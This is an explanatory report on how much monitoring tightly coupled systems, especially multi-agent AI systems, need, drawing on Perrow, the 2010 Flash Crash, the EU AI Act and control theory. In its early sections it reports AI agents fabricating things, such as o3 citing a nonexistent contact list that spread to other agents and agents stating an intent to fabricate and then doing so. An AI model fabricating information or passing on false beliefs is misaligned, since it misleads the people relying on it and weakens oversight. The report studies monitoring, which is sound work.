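# Observability requirements for tightly coupled AI systems: how much monitoring a highly interdependent system needs

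## What coupling and observability mean

In engineering, observability is how well someone can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one component changes the behaviour of another. A component is any part whose behaviour can be described separately, such as a machine, a service, a model, or an agent (a model that uses tools and acts on its own to pursue a goal). Engineers tend to hold that the more tightly components depend on one another, the more monitoring the system needs, because a fault can spread before anyone notices it. Developers now build AI systems from many models that message one another, read the same files and call the same tools, so it matters whether this rule is right for such systems and what monitoring it would require.

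A small case from 2025 shows this kind of fault. The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives several AI agents their own computers, internet access, a shared group chat and open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that, while the agents were working to organise a live event, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. The false belief spread to all the other agents, and the group lost more than eight hours, which was about four days' work because the village then ran for two hours a day. Tekofsky calls such events existence proofs, since the village holds only one copy of each model, and notes that agents from late 2025 invent things less often.

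Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran a controlled version with a shared memory in place of the chat. Six agents worked for six rounds with a common store of beliefs. Once an admission rule let a belief into the store, every agent could read it from the next round on. A separate model then answered a question using only the store. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, that model repeated the false belief in 97 to 99 percent of probes, across four model families. The test design partly explains the high rate, because the model had no other source. But an agent that joins a job halfway through with only the notes to go on is in roughly the same position.

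The error is hard to remove afterwards. When an agent reads a belief and restates it in its own words, the restatement looks like independent evidence. Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a published memory system that merges duplicates, and it ended up holding a false belief in about as many runs as the plain store did. Removing the agent that introduced the error may not help either. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of agents that pool scattered evidence, honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the deceiver had left the group.

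### Four forms of coupling, and one thing that is not coupling

Messages are the most visible form. One agent writes, another reads and acts.

Shared memory and shared tools couple agents that never address each other. When one agent changes a file, the next to open it behaves differently. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, classes this as indirect interaction, in which agents affect each other by changing their environment. The delay before a change reaches other agents can be measured. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service for fleets of agents and a test that writes a new fact, then checks repeatedly until the permitted readers can see it.

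A third form is a chain of services, where the output of one is the input of the next. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give the example of early machine translation, which passed a text through separate steps of grammatical tagging, word transfer and word formation. Each step needed its own sanity checks, which could stop an error from reaching the next step. Current systems do the whole job in one network, without these separate steps or the checks between them.

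When a cluster trains one large model, its machines must stay in sync. Each machine typically works through its share of the data, and all of them exchange results before any can begin the next step, so one stalled machine stalls the rest.

Tight coupling is coupling with so little slack or delay that a change spreads before people can step in. The training cluster is clearly tightly coupled. The AI Village in spring 2025 arguably was not. Its agents depended heavily on one another, but the effects of the false list took days to play out, and human participants were active in the chat during that time. Strong dependence is separate from speed, though much writing on the subject conflates the two.

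Components can also fail together because they are similar, without being coupled. If two hospitals run copies of the same model on separate networks, both copies may misread the same rare kind of scan. Neither copy influenced the other, and repairing one would not fix the other. A related case is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components at once, as when a power cut takes down both a system and its monitor. Engineers can record what passes between coupled components, but failures due to similarity involve no such exchange, so someone has to test the model itself to find them.

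In practice the two often occur together. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the six agents and the final reader all ran on the same model. One can separate the two by cutting the channel and checking whether the shared error persists. The experiment includes a test of this kind for two of the four model families, which switches off the agents' access to the shared memory.

The sixth risk in the Fraunhofer study is "Strong Coupling", in which a system of strongly coupled agents "may amplify errors or develop negative patterns". Darius and colleagues associate it with agents that are "too close and too similar", but they attribute it mainly to agents relying on and trusting other agents, even ones whose actions do harm, rather than to agents reaching the same decision independently. The similarity is largely a result of agents copying each other into a harmful consensus. The conditions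 they name include close links, fast propagation and weak cognitive abilities in the individual agents.

The paper infers the risk from research on how social norms spread through groups of agents, and does not measure any failure itself. Delay also plays little part in its definition of strong coupling, so a bad habit that takes months to settle in would count as strong coupling without being tight. The paper also lists the opposite risk, of too little coupling, so cutting every link is not a solution. In one experiment it cites, two agents that could not communicate chased each other around a grid when they should have split up to collect items.

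### Perrow's two dimensions

The emphasis on time comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote the book *Normal Accidents* after investigating the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow sorted systems along two dimensions. The first is interactive complexity, which means that a system has interactions its designers did not plan or cannot easily see. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book on a US health agency's patient-safety site, says that no single person can immediately foresee what a given action will do in such a system. The second dimension is coupling, which is tight when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. All four combinations exist, and Bianchi and colleagues give an example of each.

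| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |
| Tight coupling | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |

A university has many unplanned interactions, but it also has slack. If a professor falls ill, the department finds a replacement. A railway has almost no slack, but its operators can trace how one event leads to another. Perrow claims that when a system has many unplanned interactions and almost no slack, a major accident becomes nearly unavoidable if it runs long enough. The individual causes are trivial and frequent, and sooner or later several of them occur together.

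Perrow's theory is hard to use as an argument for more monitoring. According to the AHRQ summary, under this theory accidents in such systems become more likely over time whatever steps people take to increase safety, and those steps include monitoring.

Coupling and interactive complexity also require different kinds of monitoring. Darius and colleagues cite an analysis by the computer scientist John Rushby, which holds that safe components can make an unsafe system either through unanticipated interactions or through unanticipated behaviour along a known pathway. Unanticipated behaviour along a known pathway is a problem of coupling, and an engineer can put a sensor on the pathway in advance. Engineers don't know where to put sensors for unanticipated interactions, which are a problem of interactive complexity.

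Bianchi and colleagues applied the scheme to AI in January 2023. They judged AI systems to be highly complex already, because nobody can tell by inspecting a deep network how it will treat an input it has not seen. They did not consider AI systems tightly coupled yet, because few systems fed one model's output into another, but they expected that to change. They also added two factors to the scheme. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world, whereas a nuclear plant has one site. Incompleteness means that AI systems work only up to a certain level of performance. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 percent of the time.

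Their judgement on coupling has quickly become outdated. The village alone has grown from four agents to 27, running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Their definition also leaves out time, describing tight coupling only as one part having a major effect on another. Yet for a self-driving car controlled by a language model, they propose a confirmation screen that makes the user approve each operation. The screen doesn't change the language model's power over the brakes, but it adds a pause in which a person can refuse. That pause loosens the coupling only if slack is part of the definition, so the definition here includes it.

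### Observability and monitoring

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term observability in control theory around 1960, for systems that follow linear equations. Such a system is observable if its outputs and known inputs are enough to determine its internal state. Observability in this sense is a yes-or-no property that can be checked with a mathematical test.

Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" and use it more loosely. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a chapter from a handbook for engineers, defines it as a measure of how well people can understand and explain any state a system gets into, however novel, without having to predict what they would need to look up. Observability in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on the tools and the people as well as on the system. This report defines observability as how well one can work out a system's internal state from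 its outputs, which is meant to cover both senses.

Monitoring means collecting and checking a system's outputs while it runs, in order to detect trouble. O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability* limits it to reporting overall health and raising alerts, and leaves the context about inner workings to observability. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, gives it a broader role, which is to show people what is broken and help them see why "before too much damage is done". Seeing why includes fault localisation, which means identifying which component and which step caused a failure.

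The AI Village is very observable by the standards of most software. Its organisers publish the chat logs, the agents' memories and their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The agents still lost eight hours to a list that did not exist. The organisers later searched 109,000 summaries of those chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so. The search was valuable, but it came after the event. Looking for expressed intent might not have caught o3 either, which by Tekofsky's account tended to fill gaps with placeholder data and then lose track of the fact that it was fake.

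Telemetry is the data a system emits about itself, and it comes in three main kinds. A measurement is a number taken at a moment, such as requests per second. A log is a time-stamped record of an event, such as an error or a login. A trace is a linked record of every step taken for one task across all components, and each recorded step is called a span.

### The principle, and what "proportional" might mean

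If two systems do the same job with the same stakes, the principle holds that the more tightly coupled one needs more monitoring, in proportion to its coupling. Taken literally, this is the equation *M* = *kC*, where *M* is the amount of monitoring, *C* the coupling and *k* a constant, so a system with twice the coupling needs twice the monitoring. Using the equation would require measuring both quantities, and neither has an agreed unit. Most people who invoke the principle probably mean only that tighter coupling calls for more monitoring. Even then, "more monitoring" could mean at least four different things.

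- Sensors, meaning the points at which something collects telemetry.
- Speed, or more exactly a shorter detection delay, which is the time from the start of a fault to the alert.
- Coverage, the share of components, interactions or events that the monitoring sees. It matters which of these one counts: 27 agents form 351 pairs. Engineers often lower coverage on purpose by sampling, that is, recording only a chosen fraction of events in order to save cost.
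- Spending, either in money or as monitoring overhead, the extra computing that monitoring uses as a share of the computing it watches.

A system that needs faster monitoring does not necessarily need more spending on it. A training cluster may need an alert within seconds and get it from a handful of well-placed sensors. In the village, a single check of whether anybody could open the contact list would have helped more than doubling the volume of logs. Someone can therefore accept that tighter coupling requires faster monitoring without accepting that it requires more spending.

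The principle does not seem to have a standard source. The nearest earlier statement may be in O'Reilly's *How Observability Relates to DevOps, SRE, and Cloud Native*. It argues that simpler monitoring was enough for older monolithic systems because they had less emergent complexity, whereas cloud-native systems, which consist of many small services on rented machines, need observability.

That claim is about complexity. If anything, it suggests that tighter coupling goes with less monitoring, because the same passage quotes a definition in which cloud-native techniques produce *loosely* coupled systems. The parts of a monolith usually depend on one another more closely than separate services do, yet the monolith got by with less monitoring. The engineers' intuition may rest mostly on interactive complexity, even though they attribute it to coupling.

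### The nearest legal form

Two duties in the European Union's AI Act resemble the principle. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which are either AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The first duty, under the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The fuller text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after release, and letting deployers monitor the system in operation. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The article sets minimum log contents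 only for remote biometric identification, and these include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

The second duty applies to providers once a system is on the market. The current wording, in Holistic AI's *Article 72*, requires them to set up a monitoring system "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" involved. Where relevant, the monitoring must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The Act's proportionality rule is therefore based on technology and risk. The Act addresses coupling only in the clause on interaction, and the words "where relevant" leave a lot of room for interpretation.

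In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national authorities were running late. It left the wording of Article 12 unchanged but postponed its application from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also changed part of Article 72, so the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring plans but must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

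Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, because the postponement did not cover its chapter. It has little practical effect yet, since the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

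Logs of this kind probably would not show a fault spreading, because Article 12 applies to each system separately and does not require anyone to link the records of two systems that interact. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues similarly that when people work with AI, the usual logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures arise between the logged events, when it is unclear who delegated what to whom or who was supposed to be checking.

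## Why interdependence is said to demand more monitoring

Engineers who believe that tighter coupling needs more monitoring appear to rely on an argument like this:

1. Faults spread through couplings.
2. Tight coupling leaves people little time to act.
3. The health of each component does not reveal the state of the whole.
4. People can limit the harm only if they see the fault in time.
5. Therefore monitoring must grow with coupling.

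Each premise is at least partly true. A shortage of time justifies faster alerts, and hidden interactions justify monitoring different things, but neither justifies monitoring in proportion to how interdependent the system is.

### Faults spread through couplings

A power cut can bring down internet connections, and losing those connections can cause more power cuts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use this example to argue that AI systems with many connections expose other systems to more risk, and that systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks. Some of their AI examples involve similarity rather than coupling, such as an attack that works on several models because they share an architecture.

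Damage grows faster than coupling. In *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing fleets of AI agents in large companies, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) consider the average number of further failures, *b*, that one failure triggers. If each of those failures triggers *b* more, and so on, the expected total is 1 + *b* + *b*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *b*) as long as *b* is below 1. At *b* = 0.45, one fault leads to about 1.8 failures, counting itself. Doubling *b* to 0.9 raises the total to 10, more than five times as many. Once *b* passes 1, the chain can continue until it runs out of components. This is a simplification, because some failures spread more easily than others, but it explains why Telukunta and colleagues want designers to keep *b* below 1 even under the heaviest load.

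Couplings can spread help as well as harm. Both happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in a single afternoon. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the US stock market, investigated it together. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, by the SEC adviser Berman (2010), later described the sequence of events and how the staff reconstructed it.

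At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The joint report found that the investor's trading program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading volume rose. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first contracts. Some were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

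At about 2:40 the E-mini began to fall, losing 5 percent in five minutes. It recovered over the next ten minutes, but in that time hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, to a penny or less by Berman's account, before they too rebounded. The link between the two markets first spread the load between them and then spread the disruption, and nobody could have predicted which effect to expect by counting links.

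### Tight coupling leaves people little time to act

This premise is true by definition, and it supports faster monitoring. In the Flash Crash, the plunge began about eight minutes after the big sale started.

Kolt and colleagues add a reason to prefer an early, rough warning to a late, thorough one. Border closures in a pandemic work best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve little by the time they know more. A fault in a widely used AI trading tool could present a similar problem. The faster the fault spreads, the more harm comes from waiting for complete information.

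A fault may spread too fast for any person to respond, in which case better alerts for people won't help. Kolt and colleagues partly accept this. They think manual oversight may fail when a system involves very many actors, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. How early an alert must come depends on how fast the fault spreads and how long the response takes, so two equally interdependent systems can need very different alerts.

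### The health of each component does not reveal the state of the whole

Suppose two agents share a document, and each spends half its time writing and half reviewing. If they coordinate well, one writes while the other reviews. If they coordinate badly, both write at once and overwrite each other, and then both review the result. Each agent's own record shows half writing and half reviewing in either case, so someone has to line up the two records by time to see the difference.

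This problem can grow quickly. If ten components can each be working, slow or failed, they have 59,049 possible combinations of states. Describing how often every combination occurs takes 59,048 numbers, since the last frequency follows from the others.

If the components are independent, two numbers describe each one, how often it is slow and how often it has failed, because it is working the rest of the time. Describing ten components therefore takes 20 numbers.

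If components can also interact in pairs, each pair needs four more numbers. A pair has nine combinations of states, and because their frequencies must add up to 1, eight numbers describe them. Four of those eight are already counted, two for each component. Ten components form 45 pairs, so the total is 20 + 45 × 4 = 200.

If anything may depend on anything, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The description has to include the frequency of every combination except one, because the last frequency again follows from the others.

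| What may depend on what | Calculation | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Each component on its neighbours in a chain | 20 + 9 × 4 | 56 |
| Any component on any other, in pairs only | 20 + 45 × 4 | 200 |
| Anything on anything | 3¹⁰ − 1 | 59,048 |

The numbers in the last row describe what is normal, not how many sensors the system needs. In every row of the table, ten readings, one per component, reveal the system's current state. Further down the table, someone has to know more to judge whether those ten readings are normal *together*.

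The count also depends on which components can affect which, not on how strongly they do so. Ten components that interact in pairs need 200 numbers whether the links are weak or strong. Very strong coupling can even reduce the monitoring needed. If all ten components are so tightly bound that they are always in the same state, two numbers describe the whole system, and observing any one component reveals the state of the other nine.

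The figure of 59,048 is a ceiling, because no real system lets anything depend on anything. A system designed as a chain should need only 56 numbers. But designers can count only the links they know about, and an unplanned link can move the system down the table without anyone noticing. Such links are an example of the interactive complexity described earlier, and they are the main reason to accept the premise.

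#### Evidence from the Flash Crash

Berman describes a measure that looked healthy while the market was failing. Market depth is the number of contracts that people are offering to buy or sell. Traders could see the depth close to the current price, and it stayed steady through most of the afternoon. The CFTC later examined the full list of orders and found that total offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40. A few minutes later, about 1,000 were left.

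This supports the premise less than it first appears to. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the warning sign was inside one component, and a better-chosen measurement there would have revealed it. Berman also doesn't say how often depth fell that far on uneventful days, so it is hard to say how many false alarms such a measurement would have raised.

The stock market fits the premise better, because no single exchange had all the trading data. The CFTC assembled its E-mini data in a few weeks. For shares, every exchange had its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the data. Even then, the team mostly analyzed trading minute by minute, because people who knew the data had warned that nobody could reconstruct it down to the millisecond. The two staffs released their final report on 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the minutes-long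 crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule that ordered the exchanges to plan a single record of every share order, describes how the gaps arose. Each day, the body that supervises US brokers ran more than 40 billion checks on their order reports and rejected about 425,000 reports. Brokers had to correct errors within their own reports. But if one broker reported sending an order to another, and the other reported no such order, neither corrected the mismatch, so the link between their records could be missing even when each broker's records passed the checks.

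The SEC first proposed that exchanges and brokers report to the new record in real time. After objections, including about cost, the final rule set the deadline at 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The more complete record that regulators required in response to a very fast failure would therefore arrive too late to stop the next one, but it would make that failure much easier to explain.

#### Evidence from one AI agent system

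*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant answers messages and sends daily summaries over chat apps. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and can use eight model providers. Wu built 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks to protect it. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the live system was failing while every automatic indicator stayed green. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

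In one incident, an agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent used the file as a notepad, but the surrounding software used it as a control file. When the file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. Another part of the software then stripped that code from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

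In another incident, one malformed character in web text caused an error, and a logging mistake put the error messages where a model's input should have contained news. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine summary. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the output looks healthy.

Wu found that the failures that went unnoticed longest occurred in the "seams" between simple parts, where no test ran. A person reading the output caught about 70 percent of the silent failures. But Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, which, as Wu points out, was bound to make the tests look bad. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and all the incidents came from one system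 on one computer with an unusually attentive owner.

Wu also uses "seam" broadly, so that it includes the gap between a developer's test environment and the computer where the software runs, which is not a coupling between two running components. A failure that goes unnoticed for 60 days is also hardly a case of people having too little time. The study is decent evidence that a system can fail while its parts pass their checks, but not that tighter coupling made this worse.

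### People can limit the harm only if they see the fault in time

Taken literally, this is false. Berman notes that the investor's selling program had no limit on price or speed. Such a limit would have slowed the sale even if nobody had noticed a problem. Designers can often loosen a coupling this way instead of monitoring it.

Some protections need only simple monitoring. After the crash, the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share whose price had moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. The pauses triggered in about a dozen shares over the following months. Such a pause relies on a single measurement and requires no diagnosis. So interdependence demands more monitoring mainly where nobody has built in a limit, or where the right response depends on what the fault is.

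Noticing the trouble may not be enough either. Trading firms told SEC staff in interviews that they noticed the falling prices at once. They could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and many had reached their own limits on risk and losses, so they traded less or stopped. With fewer buyers, prices fell further. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent when there were too few buyers for them, and a minute later they were down 36 percent.

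Each firm's monitoring had worked in the narrow sense that it detected something abnormal and triggered a cautious response. But the firms paused at different times and in different ways, and their withdrawals helped spread the crash, which shows that monitoring couples systems when it triggers an action.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The traders lacked a good response more than they lacked an alarm. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), addressed this problem in the 1950s. As Telukunta and colleagues summarise his result, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces.

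Suppose a system faces nine possible disturbances, its regulator has three responses, and under any one response each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Then each outcome can result from at most three disturbances, one for each response, so even a perfect regulator is left with at least three outcomes. The regulator needs nine responses to produce the same outcome every time.

The law is also a useful check on monitoring. If operators can only stop a system or let it run, distinguishing fifty kinds of fault will not help them in the moment, though it may help whoever repairs the system later. But the law does not set a number of sensors or a time limit. It also does not include coupling, which can increase variety or reduce it, as it did when the ten components were locked in the same state. The law also depends on the assumption about outcomes. If switching the system off makes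 every disturbance harmless, one response is enough, though it also interrupts whatever the system was doing.

Telukunta and colleagues apply the law to fleets of AI agents. They require that

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents),

where *V* stands for variety and *G* is the gain from tools that sort alerts, summarise events and pass on only the exceptions. They treat human variety as fixed, while the variety of the agents grows with their number, their tools and their freedom to act. A company that automates the release of new agents will therefore outrun its human supervisors unless it also keeps improving *G*. They want any shortfall to block deployment.

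This is a proposal that companies could not yet use as a test. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in a working system. Their information-theoretic version of the condition has a more basic problem, which is that every oversight system satisfies it. The condition is *H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*), where *H*(*O*) and *H*(*A*) measure how unpredictable the oversight system and the agents are, and *H*(*A*|*O*) is the uncertainty that remains about the agents once one knows the state of the oversight system. The right-hand side is therefore the amount that the oversight system reveals about the agents, which can never exceed *H*(*O*). Even a monitor stuck on one reading satisfies the condition, because both sides are zero.

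Their survey of existing practice is more useful, though it is rough. They reviewed the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents and judged that three partly cover interactions between agents and none covers them fully. They also classified 62 documented failures of AI agents. Of these, 52 fell mainly under the control of a single agent. Only 9 fell mainly under interactions between agents or under human supervision, where they had expected a substantial share. Interactions between agents played some part in 27 percent of the failures.

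One classification rule biases these results toward single-agent failures, because it assigned each failure to the earliest level at which a working safeguard could have stopped it. AI models also did the initial classification. Few companies run large fleets of agents yet, so failures between agents have had little chance to occur. Even so, the results support adding some monitoring of interactions between agents, which a company probably lacks, rather than moving effort away from monitoring single agents.

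### Therefore monitoring must grow with coupling

The premises support detecting faults faster where they spread quickly, and recording what passes between components where their interactions are hard to predict. They do not support the general claim that interdependence demands more monitoring. For example, a designer who tightens a known link without creating new ones may need only a faster alert on that link.

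Perrow objects that the conclusion may even be harmful. A safety device is another component with interactions of its own, so adding devices makes a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. In the counting example, adding a monitor as an eleventh three-state component raises the 200 numbers to 242 if components interact only in pairs, and the 59,048 to 177,146 if anything may depend on anything.

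Wu came to a similar view from experience. One of the assistant's safeguards compared the settings Wu had declared with those in force and corrected any differences. It was meant to close a gap between components, but it created a new one by changing the settings it was checking, and it caused three incidents before Wu restricted it. In December 2024, a new telemetry service at OpenAI caused a similar problem on a much larger scale, an outage, by overloading the systems that coordinate the company's clusters. Wu has since adopted rules that audits may observe but never change anything, and that developers should try to retire an old safeguard before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent over the next five weeks, though Wu warns that other things changed too.

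How much the objection matters depends on what the added device can do. A monitor that can restart components or block messages has many ways to disturb the system, while one that only reads and runs on separate machines has few, though it can still mislead the people who rely on it. Safeguards also tend to be better at stopping old faults than new ones. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully caught any of them, while the checks added afterwards would at least half block a repeat in 13. On that evidence, adding checks for known faults is a reasonable way to stop them recurring but a poor way to find interactions nobody has thought of.

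## Why a connected system can sometimes be read from few sensors

When one component affects another, the behaviour of the second carries information about the first. Couplings therefore spread both faults and evidence of them. Someone who knows how the components affect one another may be able to work out the state of all of them by measuring only a few. This idea, which control theory makes precise, is the most serious theoretical objection to the principle, because it implies that a more interdependent system can need fewer sensors.

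### Kálmán's rank test

Kálmán's test for observability applies to linear systems, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. Finding the state of a system with *n* variables takes *n* independent equations. A sensor's reading supplies one equation. The rate at which the reading changes supplies another, because that rate depends on other variables in a known way. The rate at which *that* rate changes supplies a third, and so on. The system is observable if these equations include *n* independent ones.

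Let *x* be the list of *n* variables, let *x*′ = *Ax* give their rates of change, and let *y* = *Cx* be the sensor readings. The readings and their successive rates of change are then *Cx*, *CAx*, *CA*²*x* and so on, and any after *CA*ⁿ⁻¹*x* are combinations of the earlier ones. The system passes the test if the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its rows are independent.

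### An example with two components

Suppose two components have states *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are both zero when everything is normal:

*x*₁′ = *a x*₁ + *c x*₂

*x*₂′ = *b x*₂

Here *c* is the strength of the coupling from the second component to the first, while *a* and *b* describe how each state grows or fades by itself. An engineer knows all three numbers but measures only *x*₁. Rearranging the first equation gives the state of the other component:

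*x*₂ = (*x*₁′ − *a x*₁) / *c*

If *a* = −0.5 and *c* = 1, and *x*₁ is 4 and rising by 1 per second, then *x*₂ must be 3. But if *c* is zero, the formula fails, because the second component could be in any state without affecting the sensor. The rank test gives the same result, since its matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (*a*, *c*), which are independent only when *c* is not zero.

Stronger coupling also makes the estimate of *x*₂ less sensitive to measurement error. If the engineer's measurement of the rate *x*₁′ is off by 0.1, the estimate of *x*₂ is off by 0.1/*c*. That error is 0.1 when *c* = 1 but 10 when *c* = 0.01, which is much larger than a true value of 3. The system passes the rank test in both cases, but *x*₂ can be read in practice only when the coupling is strong. *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) describes a similar benefit in chaotic oscillators, where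 coupling two through the right variable makes it possible to reconstruct both from measurements on one.

Now suppose an unknown disturbance *d* from outside the model also affects the first component, so its equation becomes *x*₁′ = *a x*₁ + *c x*₂ + *d*. The engineer can still calculate *x*₁′ − *a x*₁, but it now equals *c x*₂ + *d*. If *c* = 1, a result of 3 could mean that the second component is at 3 and there is no disturbance, or that the second component is at its normal value of 0 and the disturbance is 3. The engineer can tell that something is wrong, unless the two effects cancel, but not whether the cause is the second component or the disturbance.

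Recording for longer does not help if the disturbance can vary freely, because for any assumed *x*₂ some disturbance fits the whole record. A second sensor, on *x*₂, would resolve the ambiguity. Knowing the disturbance's form can also resolve it. For example, if the disturbance is constant and *x*₂ fades, the part of the result that fades comes from *x*₂.

Most real systems have disturbances of this kind. *Structural Invertibility and Optimal Sensor Node Placement for Error and Input Reconstruction* (2019) treats unknown inputs and model errors as one problem. Reconstructing either from measurements requires a further condition, invertibility, and the paper gives a separate method for placing the sensors needed to meet it. Detection and fault localisation can therefore require different numbers of sensors, even when engineers know the system's equations. In software, people usually trace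 failures by other means.

### Choosing sensors from a diagram

The rank test checks a proposed set of sensors but is no help in finding one. A system with 20 variables has more than a million possible sets. *Observability of complex systems* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2013) offers a shortcut that requires knowing which variables affect which, but not how strongly.

1. Draw an arrow from one variable to a second whenever the second appears in the equation for the first one's rate of change. The arrow means that watching the first can reveal something about the second, so it points against the direction of influence. The result is called an inference diagram.
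2. Sort the variables into groups, so that within a group one can follow arrows from any variable to any other. A variable that is not part of any loop forms a group of its own.
3. Find the groups that no arrow enters from outside, called root groups, and put a sensor on one variable in each.

Nothing outside a root group depends on it, so no sensor elsewhere can reveal its state. Inside the group, every variable carries some information about every other, so the sensor can go on any of them. One example in the paper has four reactions among 11 chemicals, with three root groups containing one, two and three chemicals. Three sensors are enough, one in each group, and there are 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 ways to place them.

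By this rule, ten components with no links between them need ten sensors. Ten components in a chain, each depending on the one before, need only one, on the last component. Ten components that all affect one another also need only one, on any of them. Adding a link never raises the number, because a new arrow can only merge groups or give a root group an incoming arrow. If the rule held for every system, it would reverse the principle with respect to the number of sensors.

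Liu and colleagues proved that these sensors are necessary in any system that such equations describe. To test whether the sensors are also sufficient, the team generated 1,000 random systems of chemical reactions, with up to 221 compounds and 121 reactions, and applied a version of the rank test for nonlinear systems. The minimum set was sufficient in every connected system and failed only in systems that contained reactions with no link to the rest.

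They then applied the rule to the metabolism of three organisms, and it selected roughly 5 to 10 percent of the chemicals.

| Organism | Chemicals | Sensors needed | Share | Sensors on end products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 1,668 | 96 | 5.8% | 60 |
| Yeast | 1,060 | 99 | 9.3% | 78 |
| Human | 2,763 | 293 | 10.6% | 144 |

These networks are too large for the rank test, so the figures are predictions from the rule. The last column counts chemicals that no reaction consumes. Nothing else depends on them, so each needs its own sensor, and they account for more than half of all sensors. The most interdependent part of each network is one large group of chemicals that all affect one another. It contains between 83 and 91 percent of the chemicals, but in principle it needs no sensor of its own.

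### Why linear systems can need more sensors

The rule often gives too few sensors for linear systems. Suppose that *x*c′ = *x*a + *x*b and that an engineer measures only *x*c. The values *x*a = 3 and *x*b = 1 produce the same rate of change as *x*a = 2 and *x*b = 2. If neither *x*a nor *x*b changes in a way that depends on its own level, the engineer can never tell the two cases apart, so one of the two variables needs a sensor as well. Similarly, if a service logs only the total errors arriving from two other services, an engineer reading that log can't tell how many came from each. Liu and colleagues found that random linear networks of 10,000 variables needed noticeably more sensors than the rule predicted.

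Many systems don't have this problem. If *x*a fades quickly and *x*b slowly, an observer will eventually be able to distinguish them using the record of *x*c. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) note in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* that variables which affect their own rate of change, as these do, are common, for example in models of power grids, neurons and epidemics.

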